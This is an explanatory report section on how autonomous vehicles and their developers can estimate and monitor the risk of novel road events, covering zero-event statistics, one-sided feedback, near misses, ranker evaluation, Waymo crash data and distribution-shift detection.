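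The formula for the caution threshold compares expected costs, so it needs a best estimate rather than the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire in such calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose every trip includes one encounter with each of 20 kinds of hazard, and 3,000 trips have passed without harm. The upper bound for each kind is 0.1%, and adding the 20 bounds gives a risk of 2% per trip, although the same 3,000 trips put the upper bound on the total risk at only 0.1%.

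A better estimate starts from what the developer knew before the events. In the invented fleet, one novel event in a thousand is harmful. Suppose this is because 1% of the *kinds* of novel event are dangerous and cause harm one time in ten, while the rest never do. The fleet then drives through a new kind, steam pouring from a manhole, 14 times without harm. A dangerous kind would cause no harm in 14 events only 23% of the time, so the probability that steam is dangerous falls from 1% to about 0.23%. The risk at the next plume falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,300, just under the threshold of 1 in 4,000 for a mild cautious response. The upper 95% bound on the risk, calculated from the 14 events alone, would still be 19%.

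If developers instead assumed from the start that every kind of novel event causes harm exactly one time in a thousand, the same 14 events would not change their estimate of the risk from plumes. How much a harmless outcome should reduce caution therefore depends on how much the danger varies between kinds of event. Developers can estimate this variation from the kinds they already have records of, but a kind that causes rare, severe harm could easily be harmless 14 times in a row.

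### What counts as the same kind of event

Suppose the fleet has driven past or over 3,000 objects on the road without harm. The upper bound depends on how an engineer groups them:

| Group | Harmless events | Upper 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All objects | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Plastic bags | 2,400 | 0.12% |
| Cardboard boxes | 500 | 0.6% |
| Mattresses | 90 | 3.3% |
| Ladders | 10 | 26% |
| Ladders at freeway speed | 0 | 100% |

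The broadest group makes ladders look safe because it includes many harmless plastic bags. The narrowest group has no evidence, and an engineer who kept splitting groups would eventually treat every event as the first of its kind. A common compromise is to base the estimate for ladders partly on the record for all objects, and to rely on that record less as evidence about ladders accumulates.

Events should be grouped by what determines the harm, such as the object's weight and the car's speed, even when those groups don't match how the objects look. A full box and an empty one look alike, and 500 harmless encounters with boxes are weak evidence that a full one is harmless if nearly all the boxes were empty.

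O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, specifies that the events must also be independent and have a constant probability of harm. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during the San Francisco power cut. Even if every crossing had been harmless, the 0.04% bound would apply only to one city's drivers on one day. Dark signals in another city, or in heavy rain, could be much more dangerous.

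### Caution that removes its own evidence

A system that always avoids a safe situation never finds out that it is safe. This results from *one-sided feedback*, in which the system learns an event's outcome only if it carried on. If the system underestimates a danger, it carries on and the harm eventually corrects the estimate, but an overestimate goes uncorrected because the system stays away.

Denrell and March called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and novel options, even if they don't dislike risk.

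Suppose that 5% of a car's encounters with harmless novelties happen to coincide with a scare, such as another driver braking suddenly, and that after one scare, the car always avoids that kind of event. After 20 chances to meet each kind, it will be avoiding 64% of them, even though they are as safe as the rest. After 60 chances, it will be avoiding 95%.

Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias, because one bad experience then counts for less. But it also makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad. According to Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias remains even when a learner only cuts back on an option, because trying it less often yields less evidence about it.

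The effect has some empirical support. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin of executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. These executives later took on less debt and invested less than others did. This fits the theory, but the executives may also have learned something true about debt.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models working as agents that issue commands to software tools. Once a failed command and its error message were in the transcript, all six models became more likely to issue exactly the same command again. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they repeated the failed command word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the command already in the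 transcript. A developer therefore can't assume that recording a bad outcome will make a system more careful.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) introduced a mathematical model of one-sided feedback. A learner sees a series of apples and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a car, tasting corresponds to carrying on and discarding to being cautious.

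Suppose an ordinary learner, who is told the truth about every apple, would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into an apple taster whose expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋),

as Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, explain. The conversion works by sometimes tasting an apple that the ordinary learner would discard, with probability ε = √(M₋/T).

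Suppose T is 10,000, M₊ is 3 and M₋ is 4. Then ε is 0.02, so the learner tastes one in 50 of the apples it expects to be rotten. These tastes add at most 200 mistakes on average. Each wrong belief about a good apple lasts for an average of 50 such apples before the learner tastes one and corrects it, so four wrong beliefs add another 200. Adding M₊ brings the total to at most 403 mistakes on average, compared with seven for the learner who is always told the truth. With a smaller ε, the learner would taste fewer rotten apples, but its wrong beliefs would last longer.

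The problem is much easier if nearly everything is safe. Raman and colleagues show that if exactly one kind of apple is rotten, the learner makes only one mistake, because it can taste everything until it finds that kind. If exactly one kind is good, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square root of T. Driving resembles the easier case, since most novelties are harmless. But the model counts a needless stop and a death as one mistake each, and a car can't learn which anomalies are dangerous by ignoring them all until someone dies.

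A company might also find it hard to defend a car that takes risks at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that randomness isn't necessary in principle. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* proposes an algorithm that measures its uncertainty and uses it to balance learning against immediate results. A car using this approach would run trials where it would learn the most from the outcome.

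### Selective labels

One-sided feedback also makes it hard to tell whether a new system would do better than the old one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. If an algorithm would release people whom judges jailed, there are no outcomes to test those decisions against, and the judges may have had reasons that no record contains.

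Their solution, called *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An analyst takes the people whom the most lenient judges released and removes those the algorithm ranks as riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining people failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. A robotaxi company could do the same with safety drivers who differ in how readily they take over, provided it assigned them to similar routes. The method still provides no information about events in which even the most relaxed driver took over.

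### How to keep learning

The formula for the caution threshold considers one event at a time, so it leaves out the value of what the car might learn. Return to the steam, but now suppose the fleet has never driven through any, expects 1,000 plumes, and learns nothing about their danger when it is cautious. As before, harm counts as 5,000, and caution costs 1 and prevents 80% of the harm. At a risk of one in a thousand, the formula favors caution every time. These are the total expected costs over the 1,000 plumes:

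| Policy | If steam is harmless (99%) | If steam is dangerous (1%) | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always be cautious | 1,000 | 101,000 | 2,000 |
| Carry on until the first harm, then be cautious | 0 | About 105,000 | About 1,050 |

Trying it nearly halves the expected cost, because the fleet can stop being cautious in the 99 cases out of 100 where caution is unnecessary. But if steam is dangerous, the company finds out by hurting someone who hasn't agreed to take part in the trial.

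Developers can reduce that danger by running *limited trials* on a closed course, at low speed, or with a safety driver ready to take over. Waymo, for example, plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. A trial at low speed may not show what happens at high speed, so developers have to raise the speed in steps.

Another way is to learn from others. According to the summary of hot stove research, friends and bosses expose people to activities they would otherwise have avoided, which helps correct their views. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops for steam can learn by observing the cars ahead drive through it.

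When two cautious responses are about equally safe, the one that reveals the outcome is better. For example, a car that slows down for steam can usually detect what was behind it, which it couldn't do if it took another street.

In *shadow operation*, new software receives the same sensor data as the software driving the car and records what it would have done, without controlling anything. This is safe, but it is a better test of software that is more cautious than the current software than of software that is less cautious. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from his work for a company that made small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, but there was no repayment record when the officer had refused a loan that the algorithm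 would have approved.

D'Amour explains how large the resulting uncertainty can be. Suppose that in 3% of events the car was cautious but the shadow software would have carried on. Without further assumptions, carrying on might have caused harm in all of those events or in none. The shadow software's rate of harm is uncertain by three percentage points, which is 30 times the base rate of one in a thousand. Counterfactual simulation can narrow this range if the simulator is realistic.

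### When luck looks like safety

People also make the opposite error and become less careful after a *near miss*, in which chance prevented the harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager in a story. The manager's mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck, depending on the version. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one whose mission failed.

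Further experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. They felt that the risk was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choice is therefore hard to defend as a reasonable response to new evidence.

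Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later asked about 100 people whether they would buy flood insurance for a new home in a hurricane-prone area, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). One group had no information about near misses, another read about one the year before, and a third read about near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of near misses tended to act as if the danger were smaller. The study was small and the purchase was imaginary, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

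Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin argue in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people become less careful when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more careful when they see it as one that almost did. Dillon and Tinsley found in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) that people took fewer precautions after reading about a near miss without damage than after reading about one with obvious bad effects.

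This may explain why Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, found a slight increase in caution. They combined seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house in one of three simulated villages, two of which suffered disasters. After a near miss, participants could see their neighbors' blackened houses, and some moved away. They were much more likely to move if the disaster had hit their own house. The screen showed the true odds throughout, so participants learned nothing new about the risk from either experience. Despite knowing the odds, they chose a risky village 48% of the time even when the safe one paid clearly more on average.

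False alarms don't always make people complacent. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that found no evidence that Bertha's miss had a "cry wolf" effect on evacuation.

Organizations can train people to notice when luck prevented harm. NASA was better at recording and using near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance, according to research by Peter Madsen described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

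Software can use simulated outcomes to correct for luck. If a car passes 100 cyclists without touching any, but two of those passes each had a 30% chance of contact in simulation, the record should count as 0.6 expected contacts instead of zero.

### The normalization of deviance

The best-known case of experts being misled by a series of harmless anomalies is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had known since 1981 that gas sometimes eroded the O-rings, damage the design did not allow for. Each time, they analyzed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and saw the next shuttle return safely.

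The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that the engineers and managers gradually widened their idea of normal until it included damage that would have alarmed them at the start. In her account, they didn't knowingly break rules or gamble with lives.

*Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. The 24 safe flights before it were consistent with a risk of up to 12% per flight, so they would have been weak evidence of safety even if all launches were alike. But the air was 36°F at this launch, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier one, so no earlier flight had shown that launching in such cold was safe. Cold also stiffens rubber, including the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found O-ring damage on all four earlier flights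 with joints colder than 65°F, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones.

The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's explanation replaced power with culture. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. These engineers, at least, had not come to see the danger as normal, so Vaughan's theory explains the years of accepted damage better than it explains the decision that night.

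The idea is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Organizations routinely accept small departures from their plans, usually with good reason, and the departures that turn out well are rarely written about. To be useful in advance, the theory would need a way to tell harmless departures from dangerous ones, which is the same problem a consequence ranker has to solve.

Normalization of deviance can occur in an anomaly detector without any human pressure. If engineers regularly retrain the detector on recent data, a recurring event's novelty score falls whether or not anyone has found out how dangerous the event is. One safeguard is to also compare new data with a fixed reference set from the original design. Another is to lower an event's estimated danger only when there is evidence about its outcomes.

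### When a harmless history is no guide

A record of harmless events loses its value when the conditions that produced it change. For example, confirmation requests from Waymo's cars were harmless in smaller power cuts but overwhelmed the company's remote assistants during a larger one in San Francisco.

An opponent can make even a very long record of harmless events useless. The California State Assembly paper recounts how activists immobilized driverless cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Cones don't land on hoods by accident, so a fleet could have passed a million cones in the road without learning anything about what one on the hood would do. The activists also decided how often it happened, because once they had found a trick that stopped one car, they could use it on every car with the same software.

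Here the cautious response was the harm the activists wanted to cause. Making the cars less cautious could prevent that trick but allow a worse one. Suppose a fleet learned to drive over cardboard boxes after enough turned out empty. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could leave empty boxes on one street until the cars stopped slowing down, then put a concrete block in the next box. Under the assumptions of the steam example, 14 empty boxes would be enough.

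*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder version of this problem, in which people such as loan applicants alter what the system sees to get a better decision. The original apple-tasting guarantee allows an adversary to choose the order of the apples, but it assumes that a fixed rule connects what the learner sees to what is good. The box with the block inside violates that assumption because it looks the same as the others. Raman and colleagues extend the theory to cases where no rule is perfect, but their guarantee only compares the learner with the best fixed rule available. That offers little protection if every rule based on appearance treats the boxes alike.

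For events that someone could stage, developers should therefore limit how much the record from any one place or short period can lower the car's caution. They should also base their estimate of harm on the worst someone could do by exploiting the car's response, since the frequency of past harm is weak evidence of that.

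## Testing the ranking and monitoring it in use

A developer has to test a consequence ranker before a car relies on it, and then keep checking it, because roads, software and people's behavior change. Both jobs are hard because the harmful events that would expose a bad ranker are rare.

### How a high AUROC can hide a useless alarm

Suppose again that a fleet meets 100,000 novel events, 100 of them harmful, and that its staff have time to review only the top 200 on a ranker's list.

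Ranker A places every harmful event above 98% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 2%, which are 1,998 parades and people in costume. Ranker B places 60 of the harmful events at the very top of the list and scatters the other 40 through it at random.

| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Harmful events in the top 200 | 0 | 60 |
| Precision of the 200 alarms | 0% | 30% |

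AUROC compares every harmful event with every harmless one, so it depends mostly on harmless events too far down the list for anyone to review. A developer who chose by AUROC would pick Ranker A, and the staff would spend all their time reviewing parades.

### Measures that suit rare harm

A more useful measure is the number of severe events caught within a fixed *alarm budget*, which is the number of alarms that people or the car can act on. The budget needs a limit for the busiest hour as well as for the average day. Staff might cope with 240 alarms a day at ten an hour, but not if 200 of them arrive in the first hour of a power cut.

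An alarm should count as a catch only if it comes early enough to help. A car going 40 mph needs about 3.6 seconds to stop at a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared. If the alarm comes one second before impact, the car still hits at about 29 mph.

Ordinary recall treats all harmful events alike. *Harm-weighted recall* uses the severity s of each event instead:

harm-weighted recall = (sum of s over the events caught) / (sum of s over all harmful events).

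Here are two more invented rankers, tested on 100 harmful events with the same alarm budget:

| Outcome | Events | Severity of each | Caught by C | Caught by D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor damage | 90 | 20 | 81 | 30 |
| Injury | 9 | 1,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Death | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Recall | | | 83% | 38% |
| Harm-weighted recall | | | 17% | 85% |

Ranker D is much better at preventing serious harm, although it misses most of the scrapes. But its harm-weighted recall would have been 37% instead of 85% if it had missed just one event, the death. Developers should therefore publish the rows for each severity level along with any weighted total.

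A ranker that triggers a response also needs to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 1% of the events to which it gives a 1% probability of harm turn out harmful. Calibration is usually summarized as the average gap between predicted and actual rates, which can be small even when the ranker is badly wrong about the events that matter. Suppose it gives 90,000 events a risk of 0.01% and 10,000 events a risk of 0.1%. Ten events in the larger group cause harm, about as predicted, but 90 in the smaller group do, when the prediction was 10. The average gap is under a tenth of a percentage point, but the ranker has understated the risk of the most dangerous events ninefold. With the costs used earlier for slowing and stopping, the car would slow down for these events when it should stop.

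Checking calibration in this tail takes a lot of data. To test a prediction of one in 4,000, a developer needs about 40,000 events given that prediction to expect ten harmful ones. Even then, the true rate could be anywhere from about half the observed rate to nearly twice it.

False alarms also need weights, because a ranker with fewer false alarms can be worse if its alarms make the car stop in traffic. On the earlier scale, 100 needless stops weighted 10 each add up to the same total as 1,000 needless slowdowns weighted 1 each.

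### What to hold out

Machine-learning developers often test a model on a random sample of their data. For driving records this makes the test too easy. Wang and Zhou's takeover collection has about 45 clips per driver, so if a developer put a random fifth of the clips aside for testing, almost every driver in the test would also be in the training data. The ranker could do well by learning that one driver always brakes early. Holding out whole groups removes such shortcuts:

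| Held out | Weakness the test can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Whole drivers | The ranker has learned people's habits |
| Whole cities or routes | It has memorized intersections where takeovers were common |
| Whole kinds of event, such as all floods | It can't rank dangers it hasn't trained on |
| The most recent months | Its knowledge of roads or software is out of date |

A developer can come closest to testing on real novelty by holding out whole kinds of event from training. The developer can repeat the test, leaving out floods, then construction zones, then traffic police, and should report the worst result as well as the average. Related events must stay together as a single test case. For example, the seven Waymos that drove into one construction zone in May 2026 count as one case, because a ranker that gets one right will probably get them all right.

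The test should also include long stretches of ordinary driving, to measure false alarms. It should keep events with real outcomes separate from those with simulated ones. If the same simulator labeled both the training and the test events, reproducing the simulator's mistakes raises the ranker's score.

The developer should then compare the ranker with two other methods, using the same alarm budget for each. The first is a novelty score, which tests whether learning about consequences added anything. The second is a simple physical rule, such as ranking events by time to collision and speed. If the ranker can't beat the rule, the developer should use the rule, because it is easier to check.

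Small numbers make these comparisons uncertain. If the held-out data contain 20 severe events and the ranker catches 16, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Suppose the rule catches 14 of the same 20, including two that the ranker misses, while the ranker catches four that the rule misses. That difference could easily be due to chance. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, the ranker would have to catch at least six events that the rule missed, even if the rule caught none that the ranker missed.

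### How much driving shows that harm is rare

A good ranking on past events doesn't show that the car as a whole is safe. One way to test that is to drive the car and count the harm. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

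The smaller figure follows from the rule of three. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company needs 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take over 12 years to drive that far. If one person dies, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. To measure a similar death rate to within 20%, the company would need data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

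Kalra and Paddock thought the small fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's online safety data summary. That is almost the 275 million in the example, but Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. The total also combines miles from many versions of its software, so it is weaker evidence about the current version.

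The relevant number for a particular kind of novel event is how many times the fleet has met it. If Waymo's cars meet some hazard once every 100,000 miles, they have met it about 2,700 times, and a perfect record would put the risk of harm below about 0.1% per encounter. If they meet it only once every 10 million miles, the count falls to 27, and the same record would be consistent with a risk of up to 10%.

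### Producing rare events in simulation

Simulation can shorten the wait, but ordinary simulated driving has the same problem as real driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one of every 100,000 passes, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every ten such cases. The probability of a collision is then one in a million per pass, and a developer would need about 96 million simulated passes to estimate it to within 20%.

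*Importance sampling* makes the dangerous condition common in the simulation and corrects for this afterward. If p(x) is how often a situation x occurs on real roads and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, each collision counts as p(x)/q(x):

P(collision) = E_q[ 1(collision) · p(x)/q(x) ].

Here the developer can make the pedestrian step out in every run, so each collision counts as 1/100,000 of a collision. About 900 runs are then enough for the same precision. But the estimate depends on knowing p(x). If pedestrians really step out ten times as often as the developer thinks, the true risk is ten times the estimate, however many runs the developer adds.

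Another technique, *splitting*, helps when the developer doesn't know which conditions lead to harm. The developer keeps the runs that come close to a collision and continues many slightly different copies of each. If one run in 100 comes within 3 meters of somebody, one in 100 of the copies comes within 1 meter, and one in 100 of the next copies makes contact, the probability of contact is again one in a million. The developer can find this probability without waiting for any event rarer than one in 100.

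Both techniques, like tests based on past crashes, can only produce hazards that the simulator can represent. When Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a human driver, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about severe crashes, for which road data are scarce. But all of these crashes happened to human drivers, so they would not include a failure like the rounding error that shut down Pony.ai's moving car.

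### What Waymo's crash statistics say about novel events

The newest published figures compare Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas:

| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |

The last row implies about three such crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

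An independent study supports the direction of these results. In *Rise of the machines*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. The results varied between cities, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

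The statistics also give some evidence about false alarms, since a car that brakes for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers' cars, so needless braking has not raised their rate above that of human drivers. However, this reduction is much smaller than the 91% reduction in Waymo's cars rear-ending others, and front-to-rear crashes account for about half of the injury crashes in Waymo's own data.

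None of these figures separates novel situations from routine ones. Suppose Waymo's cars have met some odd situation once every million miles, or 271 times, and that someone was hurt in 10% of these encounters, compared with 1% for human drivers in the same situation. Handling it as well as people do would improve the overall reduction in injury crashes by only about two percentage points.

Some of the novel situations described earlier don't appear in the statistics. The comparison counts only crashes on surface streets, so it leaves out blocking an ambulance during a power cut. It also leaves out every closed freeway lane that Waymo's cars entered, though those entries caused no collisions. Crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo are excluded too, even if the car contributed to them. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the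 company says its cities have no appreciable snow.

Outsiders struggle to keep even the crash count up to date. Companies don't have to tell the federal government how far their cars drive, and only Waymo publishes driverless mileage that researchers can use. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents before reading them, and they call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

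### Comparing performance with a guarantee

A company can monitor its own cars much more closely. It needs to detect *harmful shifts*, which are changes in the input distribution that worsen the system's performance. A novelty detector would also flag benign changes, which are the majority.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, do this by checking whether a robot performs worse than expected from its training. Each attempt at a task gets a penalty between 0 and 1. For a robot arm picking up a mug, for example, the penalty is 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. They train the robot with a method from *PAC-Bayes theory*, which limits how much worse a trained system can do on new cases from the same distribution than on its training cases. This gives an upper bound B on the average penalty, which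 holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

The robot then makes n attempts in new conditions, with an average cost of A. If A is above B, Farid and colleagues calculate a limit on the p-value, the probability of an average at least this high if the new conditions were no harder than the training conditions:

p ≤ exp(−2n(A − B)²).

In the experiment with mugs, B was 0.1. Suppose the arm now tries to pick up five bowls and drops four. Then A is 0.8, and p is at most exp(−2 × 5 × 0.7²), or about 0.7%. That is below the usual 5% limit, so the monitor raises an alarm. In the actual tests, the monitor raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and after three with a physical arm. It raised no alarm for new mugs like those in training.

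The method can also indicate that conditions are no harder than in training, or that there isn't enough evidence to decide. Reporting insufficient evidence as a separate result is useful because people might otherwise take a lack of alarms as proof of safety.

A second experiment compared the method with novelty scores. A drone had to fly between obstacles, and its cost rose as it came closer to them, so the monitor could learn from near misses without a crash. Farid and colleagues then changed how the obstacles were arranged in a way that made almost no difference to the average cost. Each test used ten environments:

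| Monitor | Alarms after the harmless change |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 100% |
| Maximum logit | 98.6% |
| Farid and colleagues' method | 0.1% |

The opposite case was wind from a fan. Wind doesn't show up in the depth images the drone uses to choose its path, so a score based on the network's output for those images can't detect it. The cost-based monitor did detect it at the highest wind speed, about 5 meters per second, because the drone flew closer to the obstacles. The monitor was less successful when the researchers narrowed the gaps between real obstacles, reaching about 81% confidence after ten flights, short of the 95% used elsewhere.

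These tests involved frequent failures. The formula is far too weak for rare harm, since it would need about 1.5 million attempts to detect a rise of one in a thousand above the bound. The bound is also loose. Even with 10,000 training environments and the most favorable assumptions, it is about 0.03 above the average training cost, a gap 30 times the base rate in the fleet example.

Methods designed for rare events need less data. Suppose a company knows that one novel event in a thousand has been harmful, so it expects ten harmful ones in the next 10,000. If it raises an alarm at 16 or more harmful events, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled. But if the rate has doubled, about 20 events will have caused harm by then. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead of real ones, so that a robot doesn't have to fail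 first. A consequence ranker could supply those predictions, but its errors would then also be errors in the monitor.

### Keeping a running bound on risk

A company will want to check its monitor every day, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each day's test is independent and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company has a 95% chance of at least one within 60 days.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this with *confidence sequences*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability, however long monitoring lasts, though they are somewhat wider than ordinary intervals.

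Let U be an upper bound on the system's risk under the original conditions, L_t a lower bound on its risk in use after t events, and ε the amount of deterioration the company is willing to ignore. The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε.

If U is 1% and ε is half a percentage point, the monitor raises an alarm once the company can be confident that the risk in use is above 1.5%. The tolerance ε keeps benign shifts from triggering the alarm, but if the company sets it too high, some harmful shifts won't trigger it either.

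Small increases in risk take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase. A long record of good performance can add to the delay if the monitor averages over all of it. For example, if the error rate is 1% for 100,000 events and then doubles for the next 10,000, the average over the whole period rises only to 1.09%. The paper's method builds bounds backward from the present, which can make a recent change easier to detect.

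These monitors require data on outcomes, which may mean that someone has to review each event. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a method that requires fewer reviews and still controls false alarms. The general approach is to have a model estimate the outcomes of many events, have people review a random sample, and use the model's errors on that sample to correct its average estimate. If a simulator rates 0.8% of 10,000 events as harmful, but its rate on the reviewed events is half a percentage point too low, the corrected estimate is 1.3%. If the errors vary widely between reviewed events, the estimate remains uncertain despite the large number of predictions.

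The company also has to choose what counts as risk. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether a Waymo software update had failed to stop nearly 3,000 cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A monitor that counted illegal passes could have shown the update's failure much sooner than one that counted only injuries, which might have shown nothing wrong for years.

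If reviewers check only the events the ranker flags, they won't see the harmful ones it misses. Checking a random sample of the other events helps find common mistakes, but not rare ones. In the original fleet example, five of the 94,910 events without an alarm were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including one. Companies therefore also need to trace every crash, near miss and complaint back to the score the ranker gave beforehand.

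### Monitoring without knowing the outcomes

Sometimes nobody knows the outcomes in time. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg et al., 2022) presents Detectron, a method that looks for harmful changes in the data by using disagreement between models. It trains additional classifiers to agree with the deployed one on familiar data but to disagree with it as much as possible on the new data.

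It is difficult to train a classifier that matches the known answers on old inputs but gives different answers on new ones if the two sets of inputs are similar, because the classifier will tend to get the old ones wrong too. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) explains that if this is easy, the training data left the answers on the new inputs open. Detectron raises an alarm when the disagreement on the new inputs is significantly higher than it would be on familiar data. For a car that has never encountered steam, the test in effect checks whether another model could fit all of the car's past experience equally well and still classify steam as a solid obstacle.

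Disagreement shows only that the deployed model could be wrong, so the test may raise alarms over harmless novelties that the model handles correctly, whether by luck or by sensible generalization. The test also treats all errors alike, so a company would still need to assess what harm each error could do.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines the formula that Ginsberg and colleagues use to encourage disagreement during training. The formula is a smoother substitute for disagreement itself, which training can't maximize directly. With more than two classes, the best score on this substitute doesn't guarantee the most disagreement. The paper proposes a replacement and compares the two formulas on heart-disease records with five levels of severity, using only 10, 20 or 50 new patients at a time. The formulas are equivalent with two classes, so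 the correction matters only for systems that distinguish more outcomes than "safe" and "harmful".

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) aims for a monitor that raises an alert when a model deteriorates but not when only the data change. It also points out that Detectron requires retraining a potentially large network to measure the disagreement, which is a practical drawback.

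All such methods need an assumption about how inputs relate to outcomes. Detectron assumes covariate shift, which means the right answer for each input must stay the same. That assumption would fail if drivers in some city stopped yielding at dark traffic signals. Crossing those intersections would become more dangerous, but they would look the same until another car failed to stop. A monitor that received only images of the intersections therefore could not detect the change. Detecting it would require data on outcomes or on how other drivers behave.

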